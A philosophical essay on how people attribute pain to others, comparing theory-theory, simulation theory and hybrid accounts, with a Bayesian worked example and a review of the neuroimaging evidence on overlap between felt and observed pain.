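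If people do judge pain from a stored body of knowledge, they can also apparently draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Race and gender biases in assessing pain intensity and medication needs* found that Chinese observers expected East Asians to be less willing than others to express pain. By the rule about stoicism, they should have seen more pain in an East Asian face than in an equally expressive face of another race. They saw less, even after the researchers had allowed for how much pain the faces showed. The paper suggests that the observers set a stricter threshold for East Asian faces.

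Few people could produce the list above, and Alvin Goldman raised this as an objection. He asked why philosophers have done so badly at stating laws about the mind if people constantly rely on them, and how a four-year-old could have learned them. Davies replies that the same is true of grammar. Speakers can't state the rules of their language and linguists find them hard to work out, yet small children follow them. Most linguists conclude that speakers know the rules tacitly, and theory-theorists can say that people know the laws about pain in the same way.

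### Where the knowledge comes from and what form it takes

Alison Gopnik, Andrew Meltzoff and Henry Wellman developed the child-scientist view, which holds that children build their theory of mind as scientists build theories, by forming hypotheses, testing them and revising them when predictions fail. Children use the same general learning ability for minds as for everything else. A girl might first think that crying means being hurt, then find that her brother also cries when he wants a toy, and add pretence to her theory. She can also use her own falls as data, because she can observe the graze, the pain and the crying together.

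Research on children's judgments of pain fits this view but does not confirm it. According to *The Perception and Estimation of Others' Pain according to Children*, infants of 14 to 18 months try to comfort someone who is hurt. Children can infer pain from adults' faces by the age of five or six, and they keep improving until at least twelve. This slow improvement could come from learning about pain, but it could also come from developing attention or memory. Infants who offer comfort may be responding to distress without judging that anyone is in pain.

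Alan Leslie and other nativists think that the core of the theory is innate and sits in a module, a mental mechanism dedicated to a single subject. Their best-known evidence concerns belief. In the false-belief task, a child watches one puppet put a toy somewhere and leave, and then another puppet move it. The child has to say where the first puppet will look for the toy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1985 experiment by Simon Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Uta Frith in which 85% of typical four-year-olds and 86% of older children with Down syndrome answered correctly, but only 20% of children with autism did. The children with autism had a higher average IQ than those with Down syndrome, so general intelligence doesn't explain the difference.

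Recent evidence is less favourable to a module that matures early. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* tested whether people anticipate someone's actions differently depending on whether she knows a relevant fact. The 703 adults did, but the 521 toddlers did not, although the task may have been too hard for them. Culture also seems to matter. Most preschoolers in the United States, Canada, Australia and Germany understand that people can have different beliefs before they understand that someone can lack knowledge, while Chinese and Iranian children learn these in the opposite order. Cecilia Heyes has proposed that the module is real but that children acquire it from their culture, as they do reading.

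Pain attribution is particularly hard to explain with modules. In Jerry Fodor's original definition, a module can't use what the person knows outside it. Such a module would produce the same output for a crushed finger whether or not the observer knew the finger had been anaesthetised, and nobody supposes that knowledge of anaesthetics is innate. A module could at most supply a first guess, such as "injured, so in pain", which the observer would then correct by ordinary reasoning.

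Heidi Maibom and Peter Godfrey-Smith disagree with both camps about the form of the knowledge. In *Folk Psychology as a Model*, Godfrey-Smith (2005) points out that many scientists construct a simplified imaginary system rather than look for laws. They study how it behaves and use it to understand a real system that it resembles in some respects. He thinks people understand each other in a similar way, by putting together a psychological profile from standard parts. For the woman in the corridor, the parts might be a bad pain in the finger, a wish to get back to work and a dislike of fuss. The man works out what someone with that profile would do and compares it with what she does.

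Exceptions are easy to handle with a model. A law about crushed fingers needs a growing list of conditions under which it fails, but someone using a model can add an anaesthetic to it and see what changes. Maibom also argues that people can't state the laws of folk psychology because they use models instead, so there is no need to suppose that they know such laws tacitly.

Godfrey-Smith adds that a model is not itself a claim, and that people can use the same model for different purposes. Someone who asks whether the driver ahead wants to turn left only needs to predict what that driver will do, while a court that asks whether a man feared for his life needs to know what went on inside him. Similarly, an emergency department receptionist may only need to know who is about to demand attention, but a court awarding damages for pain needs to know what the claimant felt.

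Stich and Nichols would still call all this theory-theory, since *Second Thoughts on Simulation* uses the term for stored knowledge about minds in general, whether or not it contains laws. Godfrey-Smith also places the basic version of his view in the theory-theory camp. Theory-theorists treat mental states as things people posit to explain behaviour, much as physicists posit electrons, and a common complaint is that this sounds wrong for sensations, which people know by having them. Godfrey-Smith has an unusually good answer. He suggests that a person might feel fear, label it and use it as one ingredient when interpreting others, and that it then becomes connected to many other parts of the model. If people learn about pain in the same way, they need to have felt it at some time, but not each time they attribute it to someone. Whether any such model captures how pain feels is a separate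 question.

### A worked example

A nurse is walking through a hospital ward and sees a patient grimace. Suppose, with figures invented purely for illustration, that 30% of the patients on the ward are in pain, that 60% of those in pain grimace, and that 10% of the rest grimace too, perhaps because of the food. Of every 100 patients, 30 are in pain and 18 of them grimace. The other 70 are not in pain, and 7 of them grimace. So 18 of the 25 grimacing patients are in pain, or 72%. This is an application of Bayes' theorem:

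P(pain | grimace) = (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72

The nurse should reach a different conclusion from the same grimace if the patient has had an anaesthetic. If only 5% of patients who have had it are in pain, and grimaces are as informative as before, the probability that this patient is in pain is 0.03 / 0.125, or 24%.

Stoicism and pretence enter the calculation at another point. They leave the proportion of patients in pain as it was and change how much a grimace reveals:

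| What the nurse knows | In pain, before she looks | Grimace if in pain | Grimace if not | In pain, given a grimace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 30% | 60% | 10% | 72% |
| The patient has had an anaesthetic | 5% | 60% | 10% | 24% |
| The patient has a reason to pretend | 30% | 60% | 50% | 34% |
| The patient is a stoic | 30% | 10% | 1% | 81% |

By the same calculation, a stoic's calm face is only weak evidence that he isn't in pain. If an ordinary patient doesn't grimace, the probability that he is in pain falls from 30% to 16%, but for the stoic it falls only to 28%.

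No step requires the nurse to feel anything. She could take all the figures from hospital records, and a computer could do the calculation. She could also use the method to decide whether pain, nausea or grief caused a screwed-up face, which simulation alone can't do. She would weigh each by how common it is on the ward and how often it produces that expression.

Real nurses don't do this arithmetic, at least not consciously. The example shows what the evidence supports and that inference is enough to reach that conclusion, but not how people actually reach it. A simulationist could say that the nurse roughly estimates the odds by imagining herself in the patient's bed. There is some evidence that observers use the kind of information the calculation needs. *A child in pain*, a review of research on children's pain, describes observers' judgments as a product of what they see and what they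 already believe. It notes that people generally underestimate the pain of others, but less so when a medical diagnosis explains it.

### Whether simulation is theorizing in disguise

Theory-theorists have also argued that simulationists need a theory of mind themselves. Daniel Dennett gave the classic argument in 1987:

1. Someone who imagines being a suspension bridge in a high wind has to rely on what he knows about physics to decide what happens next.
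2. Imagining that one has another person's mental states is the same kind of exercise.
3. So someone who imagines having another person's mental states has to rely on what he knows about minds.
4. That knowledge must be something like a theory.
5. So simulating another person is a way of applying a theory.

The bridge example is convincing by itself. If a man wrongly believes that no bridge can carry more than its own weight, he will imagine a two-ton bridge collapsing under a three-ton elephant. His imagination can't correct the mistake, because his theory alone determines what he imagines.

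Jane Heal and Goldman both reject the second premise. People need a theory to imagine being a bridge because they are nothing like one, but they are a good deal like each other. In Goldman's version, which Davies quotes, the observer and the other person will end up in matching states if they start in the same or relevantly similar states and the same kind of process then runs in both. The observer doesn't have to know what the process is or how it works.

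This reply is more persuasive for decisions than for pain. To predict what his colleague will decide, the man can start by imagining that he has her beliefs and desires, but to simulate her pain, he has to start by choosing a suitable memory of his own injuries. Knowing that a crushed finger is more like a hammer blow than a paper cut would help him choose, and that knowledge is a small piece of the folk theory.

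Frank Jackson replied to Heal and Goldman in 1999. His rejoinder also runs in steps:

1. Simulation without a theory works only if the observer and the other person are relevantly alike.
2. So an observer who simulates someone has to assume that she is like him.
3. He derives this assumption from a general principle, for instance that human beings are psychologically similar.
4. A principle of that kind is a piece of theory, so simulation rests on a theory after all.

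The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this by denying the second step. Salt dissolves in water because of its molecular structure, and this requires no knowledge of chemistry. Similarly, simulation may succeed because people are alike, even if nobody who simulates has ever considered whether they are.

The answer works if the question is what goes on in the observer's head, but Jackson may have had a different question in mind. In a published correspondence with Jackson and Mason, Stich recalls Jackson saying that he didn't think of folk psychology as something in the head. And an observer does need to know something about similarity when it fails. If the man learns that a surgeon numbed his colleague's hand that morning, he has to know about anaesthetics to realize that he should stop relying on his own reaction.

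Another argument for the same conclusion is harder to rebut. In *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, Heal (1994) says that to know a theory tacitly, a person must have a separate element inside him for each of its propositions, which leads from his explicit premises to his explicit conclusions. The causal links between these elements must also match the logical links between the propositions. Heal then imagines unhooking her own heart, feeding it pretend inputs and using the results to predict what other hearts will do. Each feature of her heart, such as its size or the resilience of its muscle, would affect a group of her predictions, just as a statement in a cardiology textbook would, so by this definition her heart would be a tacit theory of hearts.

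A pain system that an observer runs off-line looks very much like the unhooked heart. By the same reasoning, it would be a tacit theory of pain, and simulation theory would no longer differ from theory-theory. The philosopher Sarah Robins argues that this is true of Goldman's version of simulation.

Davies tries to prevent the collapse with a distinction much like the one between supposing and enacting. An observer who supposes that he is in pain processes thoughts about mental states, and the mechanism that processes them may well embody a theory of those states. If he enacts pain instead, he processes a pain-like state, which isn't a thought about anybody's mind. Heal objects that the whole process still begins and ends with a thought about the other person, and that whatever connects the two thoughts functions as a theory. Robins also thinks that the distinction fails to prevent the collapse.

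Stich and Nichols deal with the problem by stipulating that theory-theory is true only if the information people use to understand others is stored outside the system that makes their own decisions. Heal doubts that anything central to the philosophy of mind depends on where the information is. But for pain, the location matters because it changes the predictions, however one uses the word "theory". If an observer's knowledge of pain is built into his pain system, he will lose it when that system fails, or never have it if he was born without a working one. If the knowledge is stored elsewhere, he can keep it in the first case and learn it in the second.

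### The cost of storing a theory

Simulationists also object that theory-theory is uneconomical. They argue that people already have a mechanism for making decisions, so they could run it and see what it does instead of storing a set of laws about how decisions come about. Likewise, the man in the corridor already has a pain system in which injury leads to pain, and pain to wincing and avoidance, so a list of laws describing these links would duplicate what he has.

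In *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, Gordon (2025) updates the argument with the idea that the brain saves effort by constantly predicting its inputs. In his account, people interpret an action by running their own planning system in reverse to find the goal that would have led them to act that way. In a draft on the same theme, he claims that this saves far more than the storage a theory would require.

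Gordon's argument that simulation is more economical than a theory concerns the planning of action, and it isn't obvious that it also holds for pain. A person's pain system contains no information about how far to trust a liar's grimace or how long an anaesthetic lasts, so an observer has to store that separately. He also needs much of the rest of the theory for himself, since he has to know that stoves burn without touching one each time. Once he has stored this knowledge, applying it to someone else takes little extra effort. Running the pain system off-line has its own drawbacks, because the observer has to keep his own condition out of the result and may find the experience unpleasant. The objection that a theory is wasteful also applies only to observers with a working pain system, since someone born without one has nothing to use in the theory's place.

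## Hybrid accounts: how inference and simulation might divide the work

An observer who has both a working pain system and knowledge about pain has no obvious reason to rely on only one of them. Spaulding, in *Cognitive Empathy*, argues that the open question is when people simulate and when they theorize, and that hybrid accounts don't address it in enough detail. To be an adequate theory, a hybrid account needs to specify what triggers each process and what happens to the results.

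Inference and simulation can combine within a single attribution or be used on separate occasions. The man in the corridor might use his knowledge of injuries to pick a suitable memory, which then produces a pain-like state that he attributes to the woman. On another day he might infer someone's pain from an X-ray without simulating anything.

In *A Plea for an Epistemological Turn*, Julien Deonna and Bence Nanay classify accounts by what justifies the step from imagining to attributing. Suppose the man imagines the door closing on his own finger, finds that it would hurt, and concludes that it hurts her. If he needs a general principle connecting what he imagines with what other people feel, the account is a hybrid, even if he applies the principle unconsciously. If imagining is a good enough reason by itself, the account is pure simulation. This criterion makes it easy for an account to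 count as a hybrid, since relying on Jackson's principle that people are psychologically similar would be enough. Asking which process contributes more to the attribution is more informative.

### Accounts in which theory leads

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, and George Botterill and Peter Carruthers, as defenders of theory-led hybrid accounts. On these accounts, mindreading relies mainly on a tacit theory of mind, and simulation often supplements that theory.

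In *Mindreading* (2003), Nichols and Stich give inference and simulation different jobs. An observer uses stored information to work out what another person sees and wants. He uses his own reasoning to work out what she will infer from her beliefs, and his own planning system to work out how she will get what she wants. The process starts with a question about her, such as what she will do next. A component called the Mindreading Coordinator then collects her beliefs and desires, passes them to the planning system and turns the resulting plan into a prediction about her. Botterill and Carruthers give simulation a similar job. Nobody could store a theory of everything that people might infer from everything they might believe, so observers use their own reasoning instead.

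On this account, the man in the corridor infers from the door and the gasp that his colleague is in pain and wants the pain to stop. He simulates only after making this inference, when he works out what he would do about a sore finger and predicts that she will look for ice. He may also wince, but the wince contributes little or nothing to his judgment that she is in pain.

In *An Investigation into Hybrid Models of Mindreading*, Alexandra Jewell (2016) defends a different theory-led hybrid. She defines the default process as the one people choose most often, and choose when every process is available. She thinks it will be the one that takes the least effort. Her candidate is a kind of theory that earlier writers overlooked, a network that has learned from experience which cues go with which mental states and works quickly and without concepts. A slower, conceptual folk psychology can train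 and correct it. Jewell applies this account to beliefs and desires and leaves the recognition of emotions in faces to mirroring. But such a network could presumably learn to recognize grimaces too, so an observer's instant recognition of pain would not be evidence that he had simulated it.

### Accounts in which simulation leads

Goldman calls his account a blend of theory-theory and simulation theory, with the emphasis on simulation. *How do we understand others?* (Bohl, 2014) describes Goldman as moving from pure simulation to a hybrid. A sign of someone else's pain triggers mirroring, and when there is nothing to mirror, the observer can use imagination. Theorizing helps most when the observer has to work backwards from behaviour to a mental state, because stored knowledge can suggest which states to try in imagination.

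Currie and Ravenscroft allow that some attributions involve no simulation, such as judging that the boy who found a dollar is happy. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry suggests that people may use simulation even here, to check the rule that finding a dollar makes the boy happy. The rule has exceptions, and people might notice them by imagining themselves in his situation, then set the rule aside when it would give the wrong answer. This is plausible for happiness, but many exceptions to rules about pain, such as the effect of anaesthetics, are of a kind that nobody could discover by imagining.

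### Heal's restriction

Jane Heal also puts simulation first, but she restricts it to rational transitions between states with content, meaning states that are about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this restriction with two cases. In the first, a friend wants sushi and believes that she can order it by phoning a certain restaurant. An observer can predict that she will decide to phone by imagining having that desire and that belief, because her reasons lead him to the same decision. In the second, a drug alters someone's mental states without giving her a reason for the changes. The observer then has to know what the drug does, and taking some himself wouldn't count as simulation.

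A crushed finger is like the drug. It causes the woman's pain but doesn't give her a reason to be in pain. Even if pain has content because it represents damage to a part of the body, as some philosophers hold, the transition from injury to pain isn't rational, so Heal's rule excludes it. The rule also excludes the transition from pain to an involuntary gasp. So whether the man starts from the door or from the gasp, he has to theorize to attribute the pain. He can simulate only what comes afterwards, such as her decision to fetch ice. Heal is a simulationist about most mindreading, but her rule puts her on the theory-theorists' side about attributing pain.

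Her rule treats suffering differently from pain. If the woman is a pianist with a recital on Friday, her despair follows from what she believes and wants, so the man can simulate it. He would then attribute her pain by theory and much of her suffering by simulation.

Goldman would reject the restriction. If the sight of an injury sets off the observer's own pain system, the observer reproduces the causal step from injury to pain without knowing any law about it. Heal could reply that this is like taking a small dose of the drug. But a drug acts on the body in the normal way, whereas imagining pain reuses the pain system for a new purpose, which is enough to count as simulation on the combined definition. Heal's rule seems right about what an observer can work out by thinking through someone's situation, but it doesn't rule out other ways of reproducing pain in oneself.

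### Barlassina's model of disgust

The most detailed hybrid account of a state like pain concerns disgust. Barlassina (2012), in *Simulation is not enough*, argues that people recognize disgust from faces by mirroring it and from other visible evidence by theorizing. His account covers the revulsion people feel at rotten food or excrement, but not moral disgust.

For faces, he adopts Goldman's account. Wicker and colleagues scanned people while they watched videos of disgusted faces and later inhaled foul odours. The left anterior insula responded to both, which suggests that seeing disgust produces a mirrored version of it. But the participants didn't have to say what anyone felt, so the experiment couldn't show that mirroring helps people recognize disgust.

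Goldman therefore relies on paired deficits, in which someone loses the ability both to have an emotion and to recognize it in others. NK and B, two patients with damage to the insula, apparently felt little disgust and failed to recognize it in faces, though they recognized other emotions. Barlassina thinks the evidence about their feelings is weak. Researchers judged B's feelings from everyday dealings with him and NK's from a questionnaire, which measures what someone knows about disgust more than what he feels.

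Barlassina turns instead to Huntington's disease, an inherited condition that gradually damages the brain. *Huntington's Disease Patients Show Impaired Perception of Disgust* reports an experiment with foul smells and unpleasant mixtures of food. The smells disgusted the patients less than they disgusted a comparison group, although Barlassina notes that the patients' sense of smell was otherwise about as good. The analysis of smells covered only 12 people in all. Several larger bodies of evidence show that patients struggle to recognize disgusted faces. Among people who carry the gene but have no symptoms yet, those whose anterior insula has shrunk the most do worst at this.

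The evidence for theorizing comes from Aviezer and colleagues, who asked 21 people in the early stages of the disease to choose which of six emotions someone was feeling. The participants did badly with disgusted faces. But they recognized disgust about as well as healthy people did in pictures with the face cropped out, such as one of a man holding a pair of dirty underwear in a posture of revulsion.

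Barlassina considers three ways the patients might have simulated the man's disgust. They can't have mirrored it if they can't feel disgust. He thinks they probably couldn't enact it in imagination either, since that would produce a state that feels like disgust. They might instead have covertly copied the man's posture. Barlassina concedes that Huntington's disease doesn't rule this out, because although it impairs movement, these patients had only mild symptoms. His stronger objection is that no posture is peculiar to disgust. If the man were holding a pencil, the same posture would look like a careful grip. And if copying a posture helps only by making the observer feel slightly disgusted, it won't help someone who can't feel disgust.

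Barlassina concludes that the patients relied on the folk-psychological knowledge that people who see dirty underwear, excrement or rotten food are usually disgusted. They could do this only if they still knew what disgusts people, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Disgust and Huntington's disease* (2007), Hayes and colleagues compared 14 patients with 14 people of similar age and education. The patients gave fewer examples of disgusting situations, many of which involved moral disgust, and they classified pictures of injuries as sad or frightening rather than disgusting. Hayes and colleagues concluded that the patients had lost some of their knowledge of what disgusts people. But Barlassina points out that they could still sort words such as "maggot" correctly. All of them classified a cockroach on leftover pizza as disgusting, and all but one did the same with a soiled toilet.

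On Barlassina's account, the two routes also give an observer different information. An observer who sees only a disgusted face can tell that someone is disgusted but not by what. One who sees the underwear can infer both. Inference also has its own kind of error, which is to apply a local rule to someone it doesn't fit. Barlassina imagines Fabio, who has only met people who find insects disgusting. On his first trip outside Italy, Fabio sees insects on another diner's plate and wrongly assumes that the diner is disgusted.

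One difficulty for the model is that the patients could apparently infer disgust from a face if they knew what a disgusted face looked like. Barlassina answers that people never need to learn what disgust looks like because they have an innate mirroring mechanism, so patients have nothing to fall back on when it fails. This is hard to believe, since most people can say that a wrinkled nose is a sign of disgust, and patients who fall ill as adults have had decades to learn it.

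Other findings suggest that lost mirroring may not be what makes faces hard to read:

- *The processing of emotion in patients with Huntington's Disease* (2009) describes two patients who failed with disgusted faces and also with disgusted voices, disgusting scenes and questions about what causes disgust. They may have lost their knowledge of disgust in general.
- *Problems with Social Cognition and Decision-Making in Huntington's Disease* reports that patients have trouble with anger slightly more consistently than with disgust, and that several studies failed to find the special problem with disgust.
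- Some patients' emotional experience seems normal by their own ratings, yet they misread disgusted, angry and sad faces.

Yousefi Heris (2017), in *Reading Through Mirror Neurons?*, considers fear, disgust and anger and rejects the simulationist account of how people recognize emotions. Barlassina's case for theorizing is stronger than his case for mirroring, but it also has a gap, because most patients felt disgust for years before they became ill and may be able to draw on memories of it. An observer who had never felt disgust would be a better test.

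If pain works like disgust, an observer needs resonance to recognize pain from a grimace but not from a door closing on a finger. This would fit Zaki and Ochsner's finding that expressions and circumstances engage largely different brain regions. The parallel with disgust may be weaker for someone who has lacked resonance since birth. Such a person has had a lifetime, and good reason, to learn what pain looks like, while a patient with Huntington's disease loses an ability he has always relied on.

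### When people choose each strategy

In Barlassina's model, the kind of evidence determines which process an observer uses. Spaulding thinks the process also depends on whom the observer is judging and what he wants from the judgment. She cites experiments by Daniel Ames in which people projected their own mental states onto those they saw as similar to themselves. Perceived similarity depends on context, so a runner may see other runners as similar to her when the subject is sport but see some of them as outsiders when it is politics.

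Simulation saves effort when the other person is similar to the observer, because the observer doesn't have to review everything he knows about her. Theorizing works for anyone and is the better choice when the two differ. Spaulding's main example is Edward Snowden, who leaked classified documents about American surveillance programmes. Someone who cares more about safety than privacy will misunderstand his decision if she simply imagines what she would have done. Spaulding also cites evidence that people search for information more deliberately when a lot depends on the answer, when they will have to defend it, or when the situation is unusual.

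On this view, the man in the corridor would probably simulate, since he needs only a rough idea of how a colleague's finger feels. An insurance assessor deciding a stranger's chronic pain claim would have reason to go through the medical records. But the assessor may also want to reject the claim. Spaulding argues that self-serving goals distort both strategies, because people look for evidence that confirms what they already think. So if the assessor underestimates the claimant's pain, we can't tell from the error whether he simulated or theorized.

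Perceived similarity prompts people to simulate, but the result is accurate only if the similarity is real. Two colleagues of the same age and background may react very differently to the same injury, yet neither would have any reason to doubt a simulation of the other's pain. The observer also has to judge whether someone is similar before simulating. A glance at the person's age or sex may be enough, but the judgment still draws on stored information, which can therefore determine whether the observer simulates at all.

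### What each account predicts

Critics can object that a hybrid account fits any result. Its defenders can credit theorizing when someone without resonance judges pain well, and blame the missing simulation when she judges it badly. To answer the objection, they have to state their predictions before they see the results. The table lists what three accounts should predict about an observer who has ordinary opportunities to learn about pain.

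Pure simulation here means simulation without any stored knowledge of pain. Few philosophers defend it, but it is a useful benchmark. The simulation-led column follows Goldman on expressions and Barlassina on causes. Heal belongs in the theory-led column because, under her rule, people attribute pain by theorizing.

| Observer | Pure simulation | Simulation-led hybrid | Theory-led hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
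| Has never felt pain | Cannot attribute pain, whatever the evidence | Infers pain from injuries she has learned about, but reads faces badly and has trouble judging how much it hurts | Judges pain from injuries and faces about as well as other people, except where she lacks information |
| Has weakened resonance | Misses pain or underestimates it, whatever the evidence | Does worse with faces, but much less so with familiar injuries | Feels less but judges much the same |
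| Judges someone who reacts differently from her | Attributes her own reaction, even after learning of the difference | Starts from her own reaction and corrects it too little, especially in a hurry | Judges correctly if she knows about the difference, and otherwise errs in line with what she believes |

An experiment must meet certain conditions to test each prediction. For the observer who has never felt pain, researchers need to test faces and injuries separately, since a high score on injuries alone fits both hybrids. They also need to know what she has had a chance to learn. If nobody has ever told her that kidney stones hurt, her failure to see that they do is no evidence against theory-theory. A simulationist might suggest that she attributes pain by simulating another unpleasant state, such as nausea. But she would then need to know that pain is unpleasant too, which she could have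 learned only from other people.

When something weakens resonance, we need to know what else it affects to interpret the result. Under any of the three accounts, a drug that made people drowsy would worsen their judgments of pain. If a drug weakened mirroring but left imagination intact, observers could still simulate the pain deliberately, so even a pure simulation account would predict little change. A theory-led hybrid is compatible with a small effect, since an observer may treat her own discomfort as one more piece of evidence. It could not easily explain a large drop in her pain estimates for familiar injuries if her knowledge and attention stayed the same, and a simulation-led hybrid of Barlassina's kind couldn't explain that either.

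Egocentric bias, in which an observer's errors lean toward her own reaction, suggests simulation, but Jewell argues that a theory-based account can explain it too. For example, the observer might infer the other person's reaction by generalizing from her own case. An experiment is more informative if she knows how the other person differs from her. If she still attributes her own reaction, she is probably simulating, but a correct answer could come from either inference or an adjusted simulation.

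The two hybrid accounts differ most sharply on whether someone who has never felt pain can recognize it in a face. If she can, a defender of simulation-led accounts could say that she learned what pain looks like as a doctor learns what a rash looks like. The defender would then be conceding that people can recognize even a grimace by theorizing, and would have to show that observers who do feel pain recognize it in some other way.

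## Whether overlapping brain activity shows that pain is simulated

Simulationists already have evidence from ordinary observers. Some of the same brain regions become active when people are in pain and when they see others in pain, and many neuroscientists have concluded from this that observers reproduce the pain they see. The 2025 paper *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* reports that a close link between felt and observed pain has been the consensus in neuroscience for many years but now faces serious challenges.

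To support a simulation account of attribution, the argument needs three premises:

1. The same brain regions respond when people feel pain and when they observe it.
2. The observer's activity in those regions is a simulated pain.
3. The simulated pain causes the observer to judge that the other person is in pain.

If all three premises are true, people attribute pain by simulating it, at least in the situations researchers have tested. The first premise has the most evidence and is the least controversial.

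### The evidence for overlap

In 2004, Tania Singer and colleagues published the first fMRI study to show the overlap. Volunteers lay in the scanner with their romantic partner in the same room, and coloured signals showed which of the two would receive a painful electric shock. Ochsner, Zaki and colleagues (2008) point out in *Your pain or mine?* that the volunteers saw neither the shock nor their partner's reaction. The anterior insula and part of the anterior cingulate cortex still responded whichever of them received the shock, and this activity was stronger in volunteers who scored higher on empathy measures. The back of the insula and the somatosensory cortex, which helps register where and how something touches the body, responded only to the volunteers' own shocks. Singer's group concluded that people share the affective side of another person's pain but not its sensory side.

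Avenanti and colleagues found a more bodily response in 2005, in the needle experiment that Jacob uses to illustrate contagious pain. They used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex makes a muscle twitch. The size of the twitch shows how excitable the pathway to that muscle is. Excitability dropped, and the drop depended on where the needle went in. Singer's volunteers may have shown nothing comparable because they saw only a signal. Riečanský and Lamm (2019) write in *The Role of Sensorimotor Processes in Pain Empathy* that sensory and motor areas respond most reliably to pictures of injured bodies, less reliably to faces in pain, and much less to symbolic cues.

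Later studies confirmed the overlap in the insula and cingulate cortex, and Zaki and colleagues reproduce a map of it from Claus Lamm and others' meta-analysis of 32 studies. There is less evidence about individual neurons. The 2007 review *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations* describes neurons in the human anterior cingulate that responded both when the patient received a painful stimulus and when he saw someone else receive it. But Soyman, Bruls and colleagues (2022), in *Intracranial human recordings reveal association between neural activity and perceived intensity*, mention only one human neuron in this region that responded to the sight of a pinprick. So the first premise is well supported for regions, which each contain a huge number of neurons, but has barely been tested for individual neurons.

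### Whether the shared regions register pain or salience

Researchers who look for differences in brain activity between felt and observed pain find many. Ochsner and colleagues applied painful heat to the forearms of 13 people and showed them a two-minute video of 17 accidents, such as a footballer breaking a leg. The heat and the video both activated the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate. The heat activated parts of the insula more strongly, while the video more strongly activated the amygdala and several frontal and parietal areas.

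Participants who scored higher on a fear-of-pain questionnaire had more activity in the shared part of the cingulate during the heat (a correlation of 0.61) but not during the video (−0.08). Correlations from 13 people are imprecise, but a gap this large suggests that even the shared region was doing something different in the two cases.

The most common objection to the second premise is that these regions respond to anything salient, meaning anything that demands attention. A needle is salient whether it is heading for one's own hand or someone else's. *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (Krishnan, Woo and colleagues, 2016) cites an analysis of more than 3,500 imaging studies in which the anterior insula and the cingulate were among the regions most often active across all kinds of tasks. *Nociceptive Local Field Potentials Recorded from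 the Human Insula Are Not Specific* (Liberati, Klöcker and colleagues, 2016) reports recordings from inside the brain in which painful stimuli, vibrations, sounds and visual stimuli all produced consistent responses in the insula. Riečanský and Lamm mention that people born without the ability to feel pain show normal activity in the brain's so-called pain matrix when researchers apply stimuli that would hurt anyone else. If these regions can be active in someone who feels no pain, their activity in an observer isn't enough to show that he is undergoing anything like pain.

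Avenanti's result faces a similar objection. Riečanský and Lamm think that sensory and motor responses to other people's injuries are best explained by a system that defends the observer's own body. For example, the spinal reflex that pulls a limb away from a painful stimulus becomes stronger when people look at injuries, but also when they look at unpleasant pictures unrelated to pain. This supports the suspicion that contagious pain is a false alarm in the pain system rather than a new use of it, in which case it may not be simulation.

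### Comparing patterns of activity

Two states can activate a region equally and still produce different patterns within it. Suppose felt pain produces activity of 3 in one voxel and 1 in its neighbour, while observed pain produces 1 and 3. The average is 2 in both cases, so a conventional analysis would show an overlap. A pattern analysis gives each voxel a weight, multiplies the activity by the weight and adds up the results. With weights of 1 and −1, felt pain scores 3 − 1 = 2 and observed pain scores 1 − 3 = −2. In real studies, researchers use a computer to fit the weights for many thousands of voxels to one set of scans, then test them on other people.

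Krishnan and colleagues used a pattern of this kind called the Neurologic Pain Signature, which earlier researchers had developed from scans of people feeling painful heat. They applied three levels of heat to 28 people, and in separate scans showed them pictures of injured hands and feet. The participants rated the pain each time. The signature's score was higher for the strongest heat than for the weakest in every participant. But it was higher for the most painful pictures than for the least painful ones in only 32% of participants, when guessing would have been right half the time.

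The researchers also trained a second pattern on the pictures. It ranked the pictures correctly in every participant but could not reliably rank the levels of heat. It drew on the amygdala and on several regions that people use to reason about minds, such as the temporo-parietal junction. The two patterns differed even within the anterior insula and the cingulate cortex, where their weights were negatively correlated.

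This result is especially awkward for simulationists because the participants had to imagine the injuries happening to their own bodies, which is what high-level simulation is supposed to involve. They reported about as much pain for the pictures as for the heat, yet the pattern for felt pain didn't appear. They may have vividly pictured the injuries and worked out how painful the injuries would be without activating their own pain systems.

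Zaki and colleagues, who include Krishnan's co-author Tor Wager, warn against concluding that felt and observed pain have nothing in common. The signature tracks the intensity of pain in a limb, so it could miss a shared unpleasantness. Studies that find separate patterns usually ask participants to rate intensity, while those that find shared patterns usually ask about unpleasantness. Scans also average the activity of many neurons in each voxel. In areas that contain mirror neurons for actions, only about 10% of neurons respond both to performing an action and to seeing it, and the rest respond only to performing it. If pain is similar, scans could easily miss the shared neurons. Averaging could also give a false impression of overlap if one voxel contains separate groups of neurons for felt and observed pain.

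Other research does find shared patterns. Li, Racey and colleagues (2024), in *Can the neural representation of physical pain predict empathy for pain*, describe a study by Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which participants looked at pictures of hands and only had to say whether each was a left or a right hand. A program trained to detect felt pain from activity in the right insula could also detect, from activity in the same region, whether the pictured hand was being hurt. Zhou and colleagues tested the other direction. They scanned people who simply looked at photographs of injuries and of faces in pain, and a pattern trained on those scans could distinguish levels of painful heat in other people's scans.

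It is less clear whether the shared patterns represent pain. Zaki and colleagues note that the patterns in Corradi-Dell'Acqua's study also responded to unpleasant pictures that showed no pain. In a later study by Corradi-Dell'Acqua's group, the left anterior insula and the cingulate responded about equally to pain, disgust and unfair treatment, whether these happened to the participant or to someone else. The right anterior insula had a separate pattern for each. The 2026 study *Lonelier people feel less empathic despite intact neural empathy responses* again found similar patterns for felt and observed pain in the anterior insula and cingulate of 54 people. But it also found similar patterns in the right anterior insula when people fearfully anticipated something and when they watched someone else do so.

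Some of the disagreement may come from differences between people. Li and colleagues report that roughly three quarters of people feel no pain when they see others hurt. They applied the Neurologic Pain Signature to three sets of scans of people looking at pictures of hands and feet. In two of the sets, with 40 and 64 participants, the signature's score was higher for painful pictures than for harmless ones. In the 64-person set, the effect came mainly from people who report feeling pain at such sights and was not detected in the rest.

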